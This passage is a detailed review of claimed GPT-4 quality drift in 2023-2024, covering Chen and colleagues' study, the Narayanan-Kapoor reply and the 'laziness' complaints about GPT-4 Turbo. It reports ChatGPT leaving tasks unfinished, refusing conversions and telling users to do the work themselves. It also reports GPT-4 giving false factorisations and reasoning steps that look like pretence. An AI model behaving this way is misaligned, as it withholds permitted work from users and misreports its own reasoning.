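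The same team later tested the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo on 287 such cases. It got 132 right (46%), which the team called an unexpected regression from the published results for earlier models (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2024, *Regression in GPT-4 Turbo’s Diagnostic Accuracy for Generating Radiology Differential Diagnoses*).

Other repeated tests found both declines and improvements. In a monthly test of 172 radiology questions from November 2023 to January 2024, GPT-4 scored 82%, 77% and 74%, AuntMinnie reported. Google's chatbot Bard scored 76%, 70% and 74% over the same months, so swings of this size may be common. Over a longer period, GPT-4's score on British medical licensing questions rose from 88.0% in June 2023 to 93.7% in December 2024, according to *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions*.

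Some of the measured losses disappeared when researchers changed the prompt. In *Evaluating Diverse Large Language Models for Automatic and General Bug Reproduction* (2023), researchers asked GPT-3.5 to write tests that reproduce known software bugs. The March version reproduced 164 bugs and the June version 72. The June version was writing whole test files where the researchers' software expected a single test. After they adjusted the prompt, it did about as well as the March version.

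*Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023) has a similar result for GPT-4 on judging whether statements are true. The researchers tried three ways of including a worked example in the prompt. The March version beat the June version by 6.3 points with the first and 2.4 points with the second. The June version was ahead by half a point with the third, so testing only the first prompt would have shown a clear decline that the other two did not.

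Such unevenness seems to be normal when a model changes. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2023) reports tests of several updates to OpenAI's models, using many prompts for sorting online comments and discussions. Accuracy fell for 58.8% of prompt-model combinations, but 55% of the updates helped some prompts and hurt others on the same task. The researchers also found the June version of GPT-3.5 much less consistent with itself than the March version, which agrees with the repeat runs of Chen and colleagues.

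### What Chen and colleagues say about causes

Chen and colleagues do not claim to know what OpenAI changed, and they say it is opaque when and how the company updates its models. They propose that the changed answers have weaker instruction following in common. Even if they are right, that does not explain why the model followed instructions less well. They mostly call weaker instruction following a partial explanation, although in one place they call it a primary factor.

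The researchers think OpenAI probably added a stronger safety layer in June, because GPT-4 answered fewer sensitive questions and resisted the jailbreak better. They also suggest that training a model further to improve it on some tasks can have unexpected side effects on others. Zou told Fortune (2023) that such tuning "might actually hurt this model's performance on other tasks". He compared it to gene editing in Scientific American, where a change made for one purpose can have effects elsewhere. Their experiments don't test either idea, since that would take access to OpenAI's training records or to versions of the model with and without a particular change.

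Li and colleagues guessed instead that the radiology results may have come from OpenAI optimising for competing goals, such as safety or the speed of answers. Chen and colleagues did not suggest that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse to save money, and their tests did not measure cost or speed. They also did not claim that GPT-4 had got worse overall. When Scientific American asked Zou whether it had, he said it was "very difficult to say". OpenAI declined to comment to the magazine on the study.

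## The reply that behaviour had changed and ability had not

Before the end of July 2023, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied to the study by Chen and colleagues in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, they agree that GPT-4's behaviour changed a great deal between March and June. But they see no evidence in the study that it lost any ability, or that it was deliberately degraded, as rumoured.

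Narayanan and Kapoor were answering the first version of the study, which covered four tasks. Chen and colleagues cite the reply in their October revision, which added composite numbers to the prime test and a second way of scoring the code. Narayanan and Kapoor had criticised those two parts of the method most sharply. The new results support them on code but only partly on primes.

They argue that a model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which companies never repeat because it is so expensive, and that the fine-tuning companies do regularly shapes its behaviour and can bring out or suppress abilities. If this is right, a model's abilities should stay about the same over a few months while its behaviour varies a lot. A sudden drop in a test score would usually mean that the behaviour had changed.

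### A test made only of primes

The prime test is their main example. In the first version, Chen and colleagues asked 500 questions such as whether 17077 is prime, and the correct answer was always yes. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) had picked these 500 primes at random from between 1,000 and 20,000 for *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, a study of how models justify wrong answers. Primes suited that study because a model that calls a prime composite usually offers a false factorisation, which is easy to check. But a set containing only primes is a poor test of how well a model tells primes from composites.

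Let P be the share of primes that a model correctly calls prime, and C the share of composites that it correctly calls composite. Then:

Accuracy on primes only = P

Accuracy on a balanced set = (P + C) / 2

A model that always answers "prime" scores 100% on a test containing only primes and 50% on a test with equal numbers of primes and composites. A model that always answers "composite" scores 0% on the first test and 50% on the second. Neither model can tell primes from composites, yet their scores on the primes-only test differ by 100 points.

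The original test had used only primes, so Narayanan and Kapoor tested the models on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called them prime, and the June version almost always called them composite. GPT-3.5 had switched in the opposite direction. They concluded that "all four models are equally awful" at the task and that each was guessing the answer its fine-tuning had happened to favour. GPT-4 showed a huge improvement on the composites, which was as misleading as its decline on the primes, though TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT’s degrading capabilities* reported that the decline was gone when they tested it on composites.

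A small change in how likely a model was to give each answer could have produced a swing this large, because Chen and colleagues set the temperature to 0.1. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that at OpenAI's default temperature of 1, a model would answer "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time. At 0.1, the ratio between them grows from 1.5 to about 58 (1.5 to the tenth power), so the model answers "Yes" 98% of the time. If an update reverses the original odds to 40% and 60%, "Yes" falls to 2% at 0.1. These numbers are invented, and a real answer depends on many tokens.

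### Two sets of composite numbers

The October version of the study used 500 primes and 500 composites. The June version of GPT-4 scored 51.1%, which is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that it was close to guessing. The March version scored 84.0%, well above the 50% expected from guessing. The two teams tested the same snapshot, and most of their disagreement probably comes from the composites they chose.

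Narayanan and Kapoor tested numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 that were products of two primes, leaving out any with a factor below 30 to rule out shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. This also made the test very hard, since only about 900 of the 16,907 composites in that range have no factor below 30.

Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from the whole range, so most of them were easy to recognise. Of the 16,907 composites in that range, 11,401 (67.4%) end in an even digit or a 5. Someone who called those numbers composite and all others prime would get every prime and 67.4% of the composites right, which gives a score of 83.7% on a balanced set. The March version of GPT-4 scored almost exactly the same.

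The table compares some simple rules, whose scores are arithmetic, with GPT-4's measured results.

| Way of answering | Primes only | Primes and composites with no factor below 30 | Primes and random composites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "prime" | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Always "composite" | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| "Composite" if the number ends in an even digit or 5 | 100% | 50% | 83.7% |
| "Composite" if 2, 3 or 5 divides the number | 100% | 50% | 91.2% |
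| GPT-4, March version | 97.6% | Near 50% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June version | 2.4% | Near 50% | 51.1% |

The match with the last-digit rule doesn't prove that the March version used it. Many other mixtures of right and wrong answers average 84%, and the rule's own score would vary by a point or so with the random draw of 500 composites. But if the March version did as well on the primes as it had in the first version of the study, it must have got about 70% of the composites right, since (97.6 + 70.4) / 2 is 84.0. The same calculation for the June version of GPT-3.5 gives about 66%. Both figures are close to the 67.4% that the last digit alone would give, which is some further evidence that the models used the rule.

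Anyone can still test this, although OpenAI has shut the models down, because Chen and colleagues published their data and the models' responses. About 160 of their 500 composites should end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. If the March version called nearly all of those prime, its 84% accuracy came from the easy numbers, and Narayanan and Kapoor were right that it could not test for primes. If it correctly identified a good share of them as composite, it had an ability that the June version did not show.

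The 95-point fall in the paper's first version came mostly from testing only primes. The revised fall of 33 points is a real loss to anyone who asked the question in that form. The June version of GPT-4 called almost every number composite, including primes, so its answer gave the user almost no information.

### How much the written steps were worth

Narayanan and Kapoor confirmed that the June version of GPT-4 skipped its reasoning when asked to think step by step. They thought this mattered little for the prime test because they regarded the earlier version's steps as mostly a pretence. In one answer about 19997, the March version listed every prime up to 139 as a possible factor, then stated that none of them divided the number, without doing any division. They admitted that the line between checking and pretending is unclear, and that a model that wrote out each remainder would give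 clear evidence of reasoning.

Chen and colleagues' revision includes answers on both sides of that line. When they asked the March version about 19997 again, it wrote out 33 divisions. Some of the decimals are wrong (19997 divided by 23 is about 869.43, and the model gave 869.87), but the whole-number part of every result is correct, so it is hard to call the divisions a pretence.

The March version's answer about 4323 looks much more like one. It tried 17 possible factors and wrote "with a remainder" after every one, including 3 and 11, which divide 4323 exactly. It gave the correct results of those two divisions, 1441 and 393, but still concluded that 4323 was prime. A last-digit rule would also call 4323 prime, since it ends in a 3.

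Even so, the March version did much better when told to write out its steps. It often began by checking whether the number was even, which is easy to do reliably, and that check alone could account for much of the gain.

After the reply, Chen and colleagues added a test of counting happy numbers, which is better evidence that the March version could solve problems by working through steps. It did about three times as well when it worked step by step as when it didn't, and far better than the June version, which gave the same answer to most questions. "Equally awful" doesn't describe the results on this task, though it may be fair for primes.

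The missing steps may also explain why GPT-4's default answer on primes flipped. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that fine-tuning may have exposed one version to more questions about primes and another to more about composites, and Kapoor repeated the idea to Scientific American. Results that Zhang and colleagues published in May 2023, before the June version existed, suggest a simpler explanation. When they asked GPT-4 directly whether their primes were prime, it got more than half of them wrong, but it got at most 10% wrong when they added "Let's think step by step". So the earlier GPT-4 already leaned towards "not prime" when it answered at once, and towards "prime" after writing out steps. If the June version had merely stopped writing the steps, its answers would have flipped even if its training on arithmetic had not changed. Nobody outside OpenAI can check which explanation is right,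 and both may be.

Zhang and colleagues also found a clear case of a model not using an ability it has. GPT-4 answered that 9677 was not prime because it was 13 × 745. When asked separately whether 13 was a factor of 9677, it correctly answered no. Across three kinds of question, it identified 87% of its own false claims in this way.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not report trying other prompts to get the June version to write out its steps. Their evidence therefore supports the claim that the study hadn't shown a loss of ability, but it doesn't show that the ability was intact.

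### Code that failed because of its formatting

The reply is strongest on code, where GPT-4's score had fallen because the June version put Markdown marks around its programs. ChatGPT uses these marks to display code in a separate box, but LeetCode, the programming exercise website that judged the answers, received them as part of the program and rejected it.

Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the test penalised the newer model for trying to be more helpful. They also wrote that Chen and colleagues hadn't evaluated whether the code was correct. That isn't quite right, because LeetCode accepted a program only if it ran and passed its tests. But the score counted a correct program inside Markdown marks as a failure, just like a wrong program.

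Chen and colleagues separated them in the revision by removing everything that wasn't code before submitting it:

| Model | As delivered, March to June | With non-code text removed, March to June |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52% to 10% | 52% to 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 22% to 2% | 46% to 48% |

GPT-4 had apparently got better at the programming itself. It wrote 35 correct programs instead of 26, though with only 50 problems some of that improvement could be luck. But the fall to 10% is clearly no evidence of a loss of programming ability. GPT-3.5 had already been adding extra text in March, which is why its March score more than doubled after the clean-up.

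Chen and colleagues still count the change as a problem, because their prompt asked for only the code and the June version added the marks. They are right that this is a failure to follow the instruction. A developer can strip the marks with a line or two of software, but one who didn't know about the change would have seen a working product suddenly stop working.

### Whether pre-training fixes what a model can do

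Narayanan and Kapoor's broader claim, that abilities come from pre-training while fine-tuning mostly changes behaviour, was a reasonable rule of thumb in 2023. Researchers have since found that it needs qualifying.

A textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), calls a similar view the "elicitation interpretation", the idea that post-training draws out the potential of the base model. In one of its examples, a model's average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 between two versions, although its developers changed little besides the post-training. The base model may have had that potential all along, but users of the first version could not get at it. The book rejects the stronger claim that post-training is superficial, because base models trained by reinforcement learning on some maths problems can then do better on a wide range of reasoning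 tests.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, reviews the evidence on whether reinforcement learning adds abilities. In experiments by Yue and colleagues, trained models beat their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models often caught up when they had many attempts. The training had mainly made successful answers more frequent. But Yuan and colleagues taught models two functions separately and found that reinforcement learning could then teach them to apply one to the result of the other, which they had not practised before. Qu argues that the answer depends on what the base model can already do. In Qu's own tests on three small models, some that had mastered every step still failed to improve, because they never produced a complete solution that the training could reward.

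Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, suggest judging a language model's abilities by what it can produce within a realistic number of attempts, since it gives some tiny probability to almost any text. Training that makes such answers more or less frequent changes how reliably the model uses an ability it already has, while training that brings new answers within reach creates a new ability. They put many changes to format, style and instruction following in the first group.

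The June 2023 update seems to belong there too. OpenAI said that it had fine-tuned GPT-4 to return structured requests to outside software, and the largest measured changes were in format, length and willingness to answer. Li and Liu's idea also suggests the experiment that was missing in 2023, which was to ask the June version each prime question many times at a normal temperature, with several different wordings, and count how often it wrote out its steps. Chen and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1, so they would have seen almost none of the model's less likely answers.

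The rule of thumb is weaker for the November change. GPT-4 Turbo's training data ended 19 months later than the June version's, so OpenAI must have done more than adjust the behaviour of the same finished model. The shared name is no guarantee that Turbo had all of GPT-4's abilities.

### Why a change in behaviour still hurt users

Narayanan and Kapoor write that a change in behaviour and a loss of ability can have very similar effects on users, who work out prompts that suit their tasks and then find that the prompts stop working. They say it is "little comfort" to hear that the ability still exists but needs a new prompt. The researchers who used GPT-3.5 to reproduce software bugs found a new prompt that worked, but an ordinary user might never have found it.

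Two computer scientists at Columbia University made the same point to Scientific American. Kathy McKeown said that people learn how to prompt a model and have to write their prompts differently when it changes. Vishal Misra, who had built data interfaces with GPT, said that developers come to trust a certain behaviour, and then "your whole application that you built on top starts misbehaving".

Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had got worse and thought people were noticing more of its flaws as the novelty wore off. But he thought the lack of release notes might be "the biggest story here", because developers could not build dependable software on a platform that changed in undocumented ways every few months.

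Narayanan and Kapoor expected snapshots to be of little help because OpenAI kept them for only a few months. But OpenAI kept the March version of GPT-4 running until March 2026, so developers who requested it by name could use it for three years. People who used GPT-4 through the ChatGPT app could not choose to stay on that version.

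## The laziness complaints of late 2023 and OpenAI's statements

On 6 November 2023, OpenAI moved ChatGPT subscribers to GPT-4 Turbo without giving them a choice. It told developers that day that the new model was more capable than GPT-4 and better at following careful instructions. It called the API version a preview and promised a stable one "in the coming weeks", but did not release it until April 2024. Before the end of November, many subscribers were complaining that ChatGPT no longer finished the tasks they gave it.

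In mid-November 2023, OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers because demand had "exceeded our capacity", as its chief executive Sam Altman put it. Altman then lost his job and got it back within days. On 30 November, Semafor reported that while OpenAI dealt with its leadership crisis, users felt that ChatGPT was getting lazier.

### What people complained about

Programmers complained most about placeholders. When the app developer Nick Dobos asked ChatGPT to write the game Pong with SwiftUI, Apple's toolkit for building apps, it left gaps and to-do notes in the code, even after he had told it not to. The Daily Dot's *Dawg it won’t listen* quotes his guess that the model was trying to fit everything into one message. He would have preferred that it run out of room and let him press "continue".

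Other people got only the first part of a long answer. On 28 November, Rohit Krishnan wrote on X (formerly Twitter) that when he asked for a table, ChatGPT gave him only the first three lines. He also reported that it refused to convert a file because the file was too long, and that it would not open a link or read a Python program.

ChatGPT also told people to do the work themselves. On 27 November the startup founder Matthew Wensing asked for a list of all the weeks up to 5 May 2024. The model replied that it could not give a full list, estimated that there were 24 weeks (there were 23), and suggested a date calculator. When Wensing showed it how the list should look, it wrote the list. The model could therefore do the task but had responded badly to his first request, which is the kind of change in behaviour Narayanan and Kapoor had described in July. Wensing also asked for about 50 lines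 of code, and got a few lines with advice to follow the same pattern for the rest.

The nearest thing to a controlled comparison came from Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school. On 28 November he repeated some analyses he had run with ChatGPT's code interpreter in July. He wrote that GPT-4 could still identify what to do but kept telling him to do it, and that what had taken one step now took many. He concluded only that the laziness "may be true". His test suggests that the service changed between July and November, but by then OpenAI had replaced both the model and much of the set-up around it. According to Digital Trends' *Here’s why people are saying GPT-4 is getting ‘lazy’*, Mollick thought the problem might be temporary and might come from overloaded systems or a change in the hidden prompt.

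Some complaints had little to do with unfinished work. Krishnan said that ChatGPT used its image generator when he wanted the code interpreter. The technology writer Andrew Curran found the model less creative and less able to stay in a role. According to *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’* (Nagpaul, 2024), a Reddit user who asked for three or four sentences at most got ten. A cause that only made answers shorter can't explain that case.

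Users disagreed about how much of this was the model's fault. A programmer on Reddit argued on 27 November that the new version was exceptionally good at following instructions but "somewhat directionless by default", so people needed to give it more detail. Another user replied that he had built about six custom versions of ChatGPT with very precise instructions, and that the model still regularly ignored them. Several people said it helped to tell ChatGPT they had no fingers or no hands.

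### How many people were affected

There is no public estimate of what share of GPT-4 users had the problem. Free users had GPT-3.5, so the complaints about GPT-4 came from subscribers and developers. Nagpaul counted dozens of complaints on Reddit, but people who received all their code had little reason to post about it. OpenAI's first post on the subject had more than four million views within a week, according to PJ Media (2023), but that reflects interest in the story rather than how many users were affected.

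Some people would have complained in any month. In June 2023, five months before GPT-4 Turbo, a Reddit user had already asked whether GPT-4 was becoming lazy "or is it me?", and another replied, "Oh hey it's this post again". OpenAI could have compared how often people repeated a request before and after GPT-4 Turbo's release, but it published no such comparison.

Semafor also reported that two OpenAI employees had publicly attributed at least some of the cases to a known software bug, but it did not describe the bug. If the employees were right, some of the November complaints were unrelated to how OpenAI trained the model. OpenAI did not mention a bug in its later statements about laziness.

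### What OpenAI said in December

OpenAI (2023) responded from ChatGPT's account on X on the evening of 7 December in the United States (8 December in Europe). It said that it had heard the feedback about GPT-4 "getting lazier" and had not updated the model since 11 November. It added that the laziness "certainly isn't intentional", that "model behavior can be unpredictable", and that it was looking into a fix.

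OpenAI's denial covered only the period from 11 November to 7 December. A change on or before 11 November could still have made the model lazier, and GPT-4 Turbo had replaced the previous model only on 6 November. The post is therefore consistent with users being right that something had changed.

The statement most naturally means that OpenAI last updated ChatGPT's model on 11 November, but the company's release notes have entries for 6 and 21 November and none about a new model in between. OpenAI may have finished moving subscribers to GPT-4 Turbo that day, or it may have put a slightly newer version into the app. In the second case, the app was no longer running exactly the same weights as gpt-4-1106-preview, the snapshot that outsiders could test.

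Many readers took the post to mean that an unchanged model had become lazier. According to Analytics Drift, one user asked how that could happen to something that is just a file. OpenAI answered on 8 December that "the idea is not that the model has somehow changed itself since Nov 11th" (post reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable). It explained that differences in behaviour can be subtle, that only some prompts "may be degraded", and that customers and employees may take a long time to notice.

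OpenAI conceded more in this second post than in the first. If the model had not changed since 11 November, prompts could only be degraded compared with a previous version. On this account, the model got worse at some requests when OpenAI updated it, and complaints peaked more than two weeks later because people needed time to run into the problem and compare notes. But OpenAI said only that prompts "may" be degraded, and it did not say which ones or whether it had reproduced any of the failures.

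OpenAI's statement left two other things open. An update to "the model" most naturally means new weights, so the denial doesn't clearly cover the system prompt, the tools or the serving software, any of which OpenAI could have changed in late November. The date in ChatGPT's system prompt changed automatically every day, which led to the hypothesis that the model did less work because it was December. And laziness that "isn't intentional" could still be a side effect of a deliberate change, such as training the model to write more concisely.

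OpenAI then wrote, about training in general, that two training runs on the same data can produce models that differ noticeably in personality, writing style and how often they refuse. The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* quotes OpenAI's description of the process as an "artisanal, multi-person effort". OpenAI never said that these remarks explained the laziness, and they would help explain it only if it had arrived with a new model, rather than beginning in late November in a model nobody had retrained.

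On 9 December OpenAI described how it decides whether to release a model. It tests the model on fixed sets of questions, then runs A/B tests, in which some users get the new model and others the old one, and it tries to judge whether the new one is an improvement "for real users". A model can pass such a test and still be much worse for some people. Suppose users prefer the new model 60% of the time on 95% of requests, but only 20% of the time on the other 5%, which are long coding jobs. Overall they prefer it 58% of the time (0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 20), and a company looking at the average would release it. This invented example shows how OpenAI's testing and the programmers' complaints could both have been sound.

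Will DePue, an OpenAI researcher who had asked users for examples on 27 November, wrote that the company was "working on fixing a recent laziness issue", according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled*. He attributed such problems to the repeated adjustments involved in serving so many uses. He treated the laziness as real, which the first official post had avoided doing, but did little to explain its cause.

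### How the press misread the posts

Several outlets overstated the contents of the first post. Dataconomy (2023) reported that OpenAI had "finally confirmed" that ChatGPT was lazier. Griffin (2023), in *ChatGPT users complain the AI is getting lazy and sassy*, more carefully noted that OpenAI had not indicated whether it found the complaints convincing.

MSPoweruser's *OpenAI confirms ChatGPT getting 'lazier', working on a fix* misread OpenAI's statement. It reported that GPT-4 had become lazy because OpenAI had not updated it since 11 November, and that OpenAI had not meant to skip the updates. But a model with fixed weights doesn't degrade over time. OpenAI mentioned the lack of updates to show that it had not caused a recent change, and "this certainly isn't intentional" refers to the laziness. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will be ‘much less lazy’ in future* made nearly the opposite mistake,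 reporting that OpenAI had revealed in December that the model became lazy "after an update". OpenAI did not say this, though it may well be true.

The December posts, including the one about training runs, were unsigned and came from the ChatGPT account. Nagpaul wrongly attributed them to Altman in Fortune in February 2024, and VCPost's *Lazy ChatGPT?* (2024) repeated the error, citing Fortune. Readers who believe that Altman personally vouched for the model give the denial too much weight.

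### The January update and Altman's remark

Complaints continued into January 2024, when Slashdot excerpted a Guardian column that described ChatGPT stopping halfway through a task until the user pleaded with it. The column said nobody really knew why.

On 25 January 2024, seven weeks after its first post, OpenAI released gpt-4-0125-preview. It said this version completed tasks such as code generation more thoroughly than the previous preview and was "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness' where the model doesn't complete a task". This was OpenAI's clearest concession about the problem, because it tied the laziness to a particular snapshot, the GPT-4 Turbo of 6 November. ChatGPT's system prompt can't be the whole explanation, because developers who use the API write their own, and OpenAI evidently thought they needed a less lazy model too.

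The wording is still narrow. OpenAI compared the new preview only with the old one and did not say that GPT-4 Turbo had been lazier than the GPT-4 it replaced. It said the new model was "intended to reduce" laziness, but did not promise to eliminate it or report a measured improvement. Its definition of laziness covered unfinished tasks, but not picking the wrong tool or losing track of a role. In the same paragraph, OpenAI announced a fix for faulty text in languages other than English and called that fault a bug, but it did not call laziness one.

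In a post on X on 4 February, quoted by VCPost, Altman joked that GPT-4 had been slow to keep its new year's resolutions and said it "should be much less lazy now". News outlets linked the remark to a software update. OpenAI had probably just moved ChatGPT to the January model or something close to it, but the app's release notes don't mention the change. Altman gave no figures and no cause, and only tests by outsiders can show whether GPT-4 actually became less lazy.

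Some developers noticed no improvement. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT4-Turbo more "stupid/lazy"*, one developer quoted the official description of the January model, and others kept reporting code with "…" in place of the rest. One asked for about 30 historical events in date order. The model summarised 1940 to 1945 in one entry and referred him to the archives, the source of the events he had given it. Like the November complaints, these are anecdotes from people with a reason to be annoyed, and nobody in the thread supplied counts.

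### No cause since

OpenAI has published no cause for the laziness in the nearly three years since Altman's remark, though an employee may have said more in a talk or post that left little trace. The most obvious occasion for an explanation was Dwarkesh Patel's May 2024 interview with John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who then led its post-training, but laziness never comes up in the transcript, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. Patel did ask why chatbots are so wordy, and Schulman suggested that the people who rate answers usually see one message at a time, so an answer that covers every possibility looks more complete than a short one. That would push a model towards longer answers, which makes it harder to blame the laziness simply on human ratings. Schulman also agreed that post-training accounted for most of the rise of about 100 points in GPT-4's rating since its first release.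 OpenAI was therefore changing GPT-4's behaviour a good deal during this period, though he did not list the individual changes.

OpenAI has explained other faults quickly. When ChatGPT began to produce gibberish on 20 February 2024, the company published an explanation about 25 hours after it started to investigate. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces the fault to an optimisation that made the software choose slightly wrong numbers for tokens when it ran on certain arrangements of chips. After GPT-4o became too flattering in April 2025, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, though Willison (2025) found its post "relatively thin".

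In both of those cases, OpenAI could point to a recent change and undo it. The laziness complaints built up over weeks, concerned only some requests, and may have come with a model that OpenAI did not want to withdraw. OpenAI's silence could mean that it found a cause and preferred not to publish it, but it is just as possible that engineers trained the January model on more examples of finished work, saw the complaints fall, and never worked out why the November model had left work unfinished.

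## Four explanations: more demanding users, cost savings, safety tuning and training side effects

OpenAI never published a cause. Most outside explanations were that users had become more demanding, that OpenAI was saving money, that safety training had made the model refuse too much, or that a change in training had given it an unwanted habit. People made much the same arguments in the summer of 2023 and again that autumn, although the evidence from the two periods differs. Each explanation implies that different requests should have gone wrong, and in different places.

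| Explanation | What changed | Where the problem should appear | Which requests should suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| More demanding users | The users | In any model that people use heavily | All kinds, in proportion to use |
| Cost savings | OpenAI's preferred answer length | Mainly in the app, where subscribers pay a flat fee | Those that need long answers |
| Safety tuning | How readily the model refuses | In the app and the API | Those close to a risky subject |
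| Training side effect | The weights, in a way OpenAI didn't intend | In the app and the API, from the day the new weights arrive | Particular kinds, hard to guess beforehand |

These explanations can overlap. If OpenAI had trained the model to be brief to save money, placeholders in code could still have been an unintended side effect.

### More demanding users

Alistair Barr's July 2023 article *The world's most-powerful AI model suddenly got 'lazier' and 'dumber.'* collected several weeks of complaints about GPT-4. Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice-president of product, replied on Twitter on 13 July that the company had not made GPT-4 dumber and that "we make each new version smarter than the previous one". His working hypothesis was that "when you use it more heavily, you start noticing issues you didn't see before."

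Welinder also asked for examples of where GPT-4 had got worse. The Decoder reported that someone sent him a question the model answered correctly only on the second attempt, and that he called this a bug. He thus accepted that the service had faults but denied that the model had become less intelligent. A week later Willison took the same view in his remark about the novelty wearing off. In December someone replying to OpenAI's first post on laziness asked whether people's expectations were rising or whether they were using the model for a wider range of tasks.

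An unchanged model can attract more complaints over time. People who try a chatbot for the first time are impressed that it can write a program at all. After three months they take that for granted and notice the bugs. They also give it harder work. Someone who began with ten-line functions in March may be asking for whole applications by June, and if the model fails more often on longer tasks, it will seem to have become worse.

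Memory makes this worse, because people tend to remember, save and repeat the requests that went well. If a model succeeds at some job four times out of five, and a user repeats only the jobs that worked the first time, one in five will now fail and none can improve. The user sees a decline even though the model is the same. This may have affected Mollick's November repeat of his July analyses, since he did not say how he had picked them.

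The number of posts complaining about GPT-4 can also multiply while the number of failures stays flat. A user who gets half a program at first just asks again, but after seeing a few widely shared posts about "lazy" GPT-4, the same user recognises the failure and posts a screenshot of it.

This explanation fits quite well with a model that OpenAI last updated on 11 November. If 2% of long requests came back unfinished and each subscriber made one such request a day, 13% of subscribers would have seen the problem at least once after a week, and 41% by 7 December, when OpenAI replied. Complaints would have grown throughout that time without any further change to the model. These figures are invented, but the share of subscribers affected would follow the same pattern with others.

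That calculation explains why complaints kept rising after 11 November. It doesn't show why the model left 2% of the requests unfinished, or whether its predecessor had done so too. The claim that nothing at all had changed is much harder to defend. In the summer, Chen and colleagues had measured large differences between the two GPT-4 snapshots within days of Welinder's denial, and in the autumn OpenAI had just replaced the model.

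The content of the complaints also changed. In July, Barr's users described weaker logic, more errors, forgotten information, looping output and missing brackets, as one would expect from people noticing faults in general, though one of them called the model "lazier". In late November the complaints were mostly about unfinished work. Disappointment alone would not explain this focus on one fault, though a catchy label might explain some of it.

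Welinder thought heavy users were discovering faults that GPT-4 already had. Christi Kennedy, a developer whom Barr quotes, wrote that people who weren't pushing GPT-4 wouldn't notice how much worse it had become. Heavy users' complaints fit both explanations, so deciding between them requires putting a fixed set of questions to both versions of the model.

The best evidence against this explanation for the autumn complaints is that OpenAI released a snapshot in January 2024 that was intended to reduce laziness. Companies don't usually retrain a model to fix a problem that users only imagined, though OpenAI could have made the model more thorough because customers wanted it, even if GPT-4 Turbo had been no worse than the model before it. But OpenAI's own staff seemed to recognise the problem. Owen Campbell-Moore, a product manager for the API, told one user in November that a bug was responsible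 and said, with some sarcasm, that he too was going crazy at being told to write his own code, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Accuse OpenAI Of Nerfing The AI Bot*. OpenAI thanked him, among others, in its January announcement.

Users have also kept complaining, through many different models, that ChatGPT has recently got worse. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of posts on the largest Reddit forum about the chatbot, tracks "perception of recent drops in quality" as a separate topic. A wave of such posts is therefore weak evidence that a particular update did harm.

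### Cost savings

Many users thought OpenAI was shortening answers to save money. On OpenAI's forum they called this "nerfing", a gaming term for deliberately weakening something. Semafor pointed out in November 2023 that a lazier chatbot would save OpenAI money and ease the strain on its systems. It cited an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis, made before GPT-4 came out, that ChatGPT was costing nearly $700,000 a day. OpenAI had also just stopped taking new subscribers because it lacked capacity.

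OpenAI did have a financial incentive to shorten answers, and API prices give an idea of how large it was. A 200-line program is perhaps 2,000 tokens long, which would cost six cents at GPT-4 Turbo's price of $0.03 per thousand output tokens. A subscriber who asked for ten such programs a day would use $18 worth of output in a month, on a plan that cost $20. If the model wrote only 30 lines of each program and left the rest as a comment, the same requests would come to about $2.70. OpenAI's costs were presumably lower than its prices, but under a flat fee each extra line still added to its costs without bringing in revenue.

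OpenAI charges API customers for each token, so shorter answers reduce its revenue. Cutting a program from 2,000 tokens to 300 loses it five cents in sales. GPT-4 Turbo's laziness also affected the API, since the January fix was a new API model. On the day it launched Turbo, OpenAI also doubled the tokens-per-minute limit for paying GPT-4 customers. It would be unlikely to do that if it urgently needed to generate less text, although it could have been short of capacity for the app and not the API.

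Unfinished answers may not save OpenAI much money. If a subscriber gets the 2,000-token program in four parts of 500 tokens each, the model still writes all 2,000 tokens, and it also rereads 500, then 1,000, then 1,500 tokens of its earlier work. At Turbo's prices, that rereading adds three cents to the six cents for writing the program. OpenAI saves money only when the user gives up or finishes the job by hand.

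#### Cheaper tokens and fewer tokens

The best-known fact in favour of the cost-savings explanation is that GPT-4 Turbo was cheaper than GPT-4. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-4 Turbo* says the company designed the model to be "a cheaper, better version of GPT-4", so cost did matter. But the cost of an answer is the number of tokens multiplied by the cost of each one. Turbo's price cut reflects a lower cost per token, while the complaints about laziness concern the number of tokens. Once OpenAI had made each token cheaper, it had less reason to want fewer of them.

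One way to cut costs is distillation, in which a company trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The Decoder reported a hypothesis that OpenAI had distilled GPT-4 Turbo further to save money and that the model had lost some memorised solutions to programming problems in the process. Such a loss of capability would probably show up mainly as wrong answers. Wensing's list of weeks seems to be a different problem, because the model wrote it out correctly once he showed it the layout.

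#### The output limit

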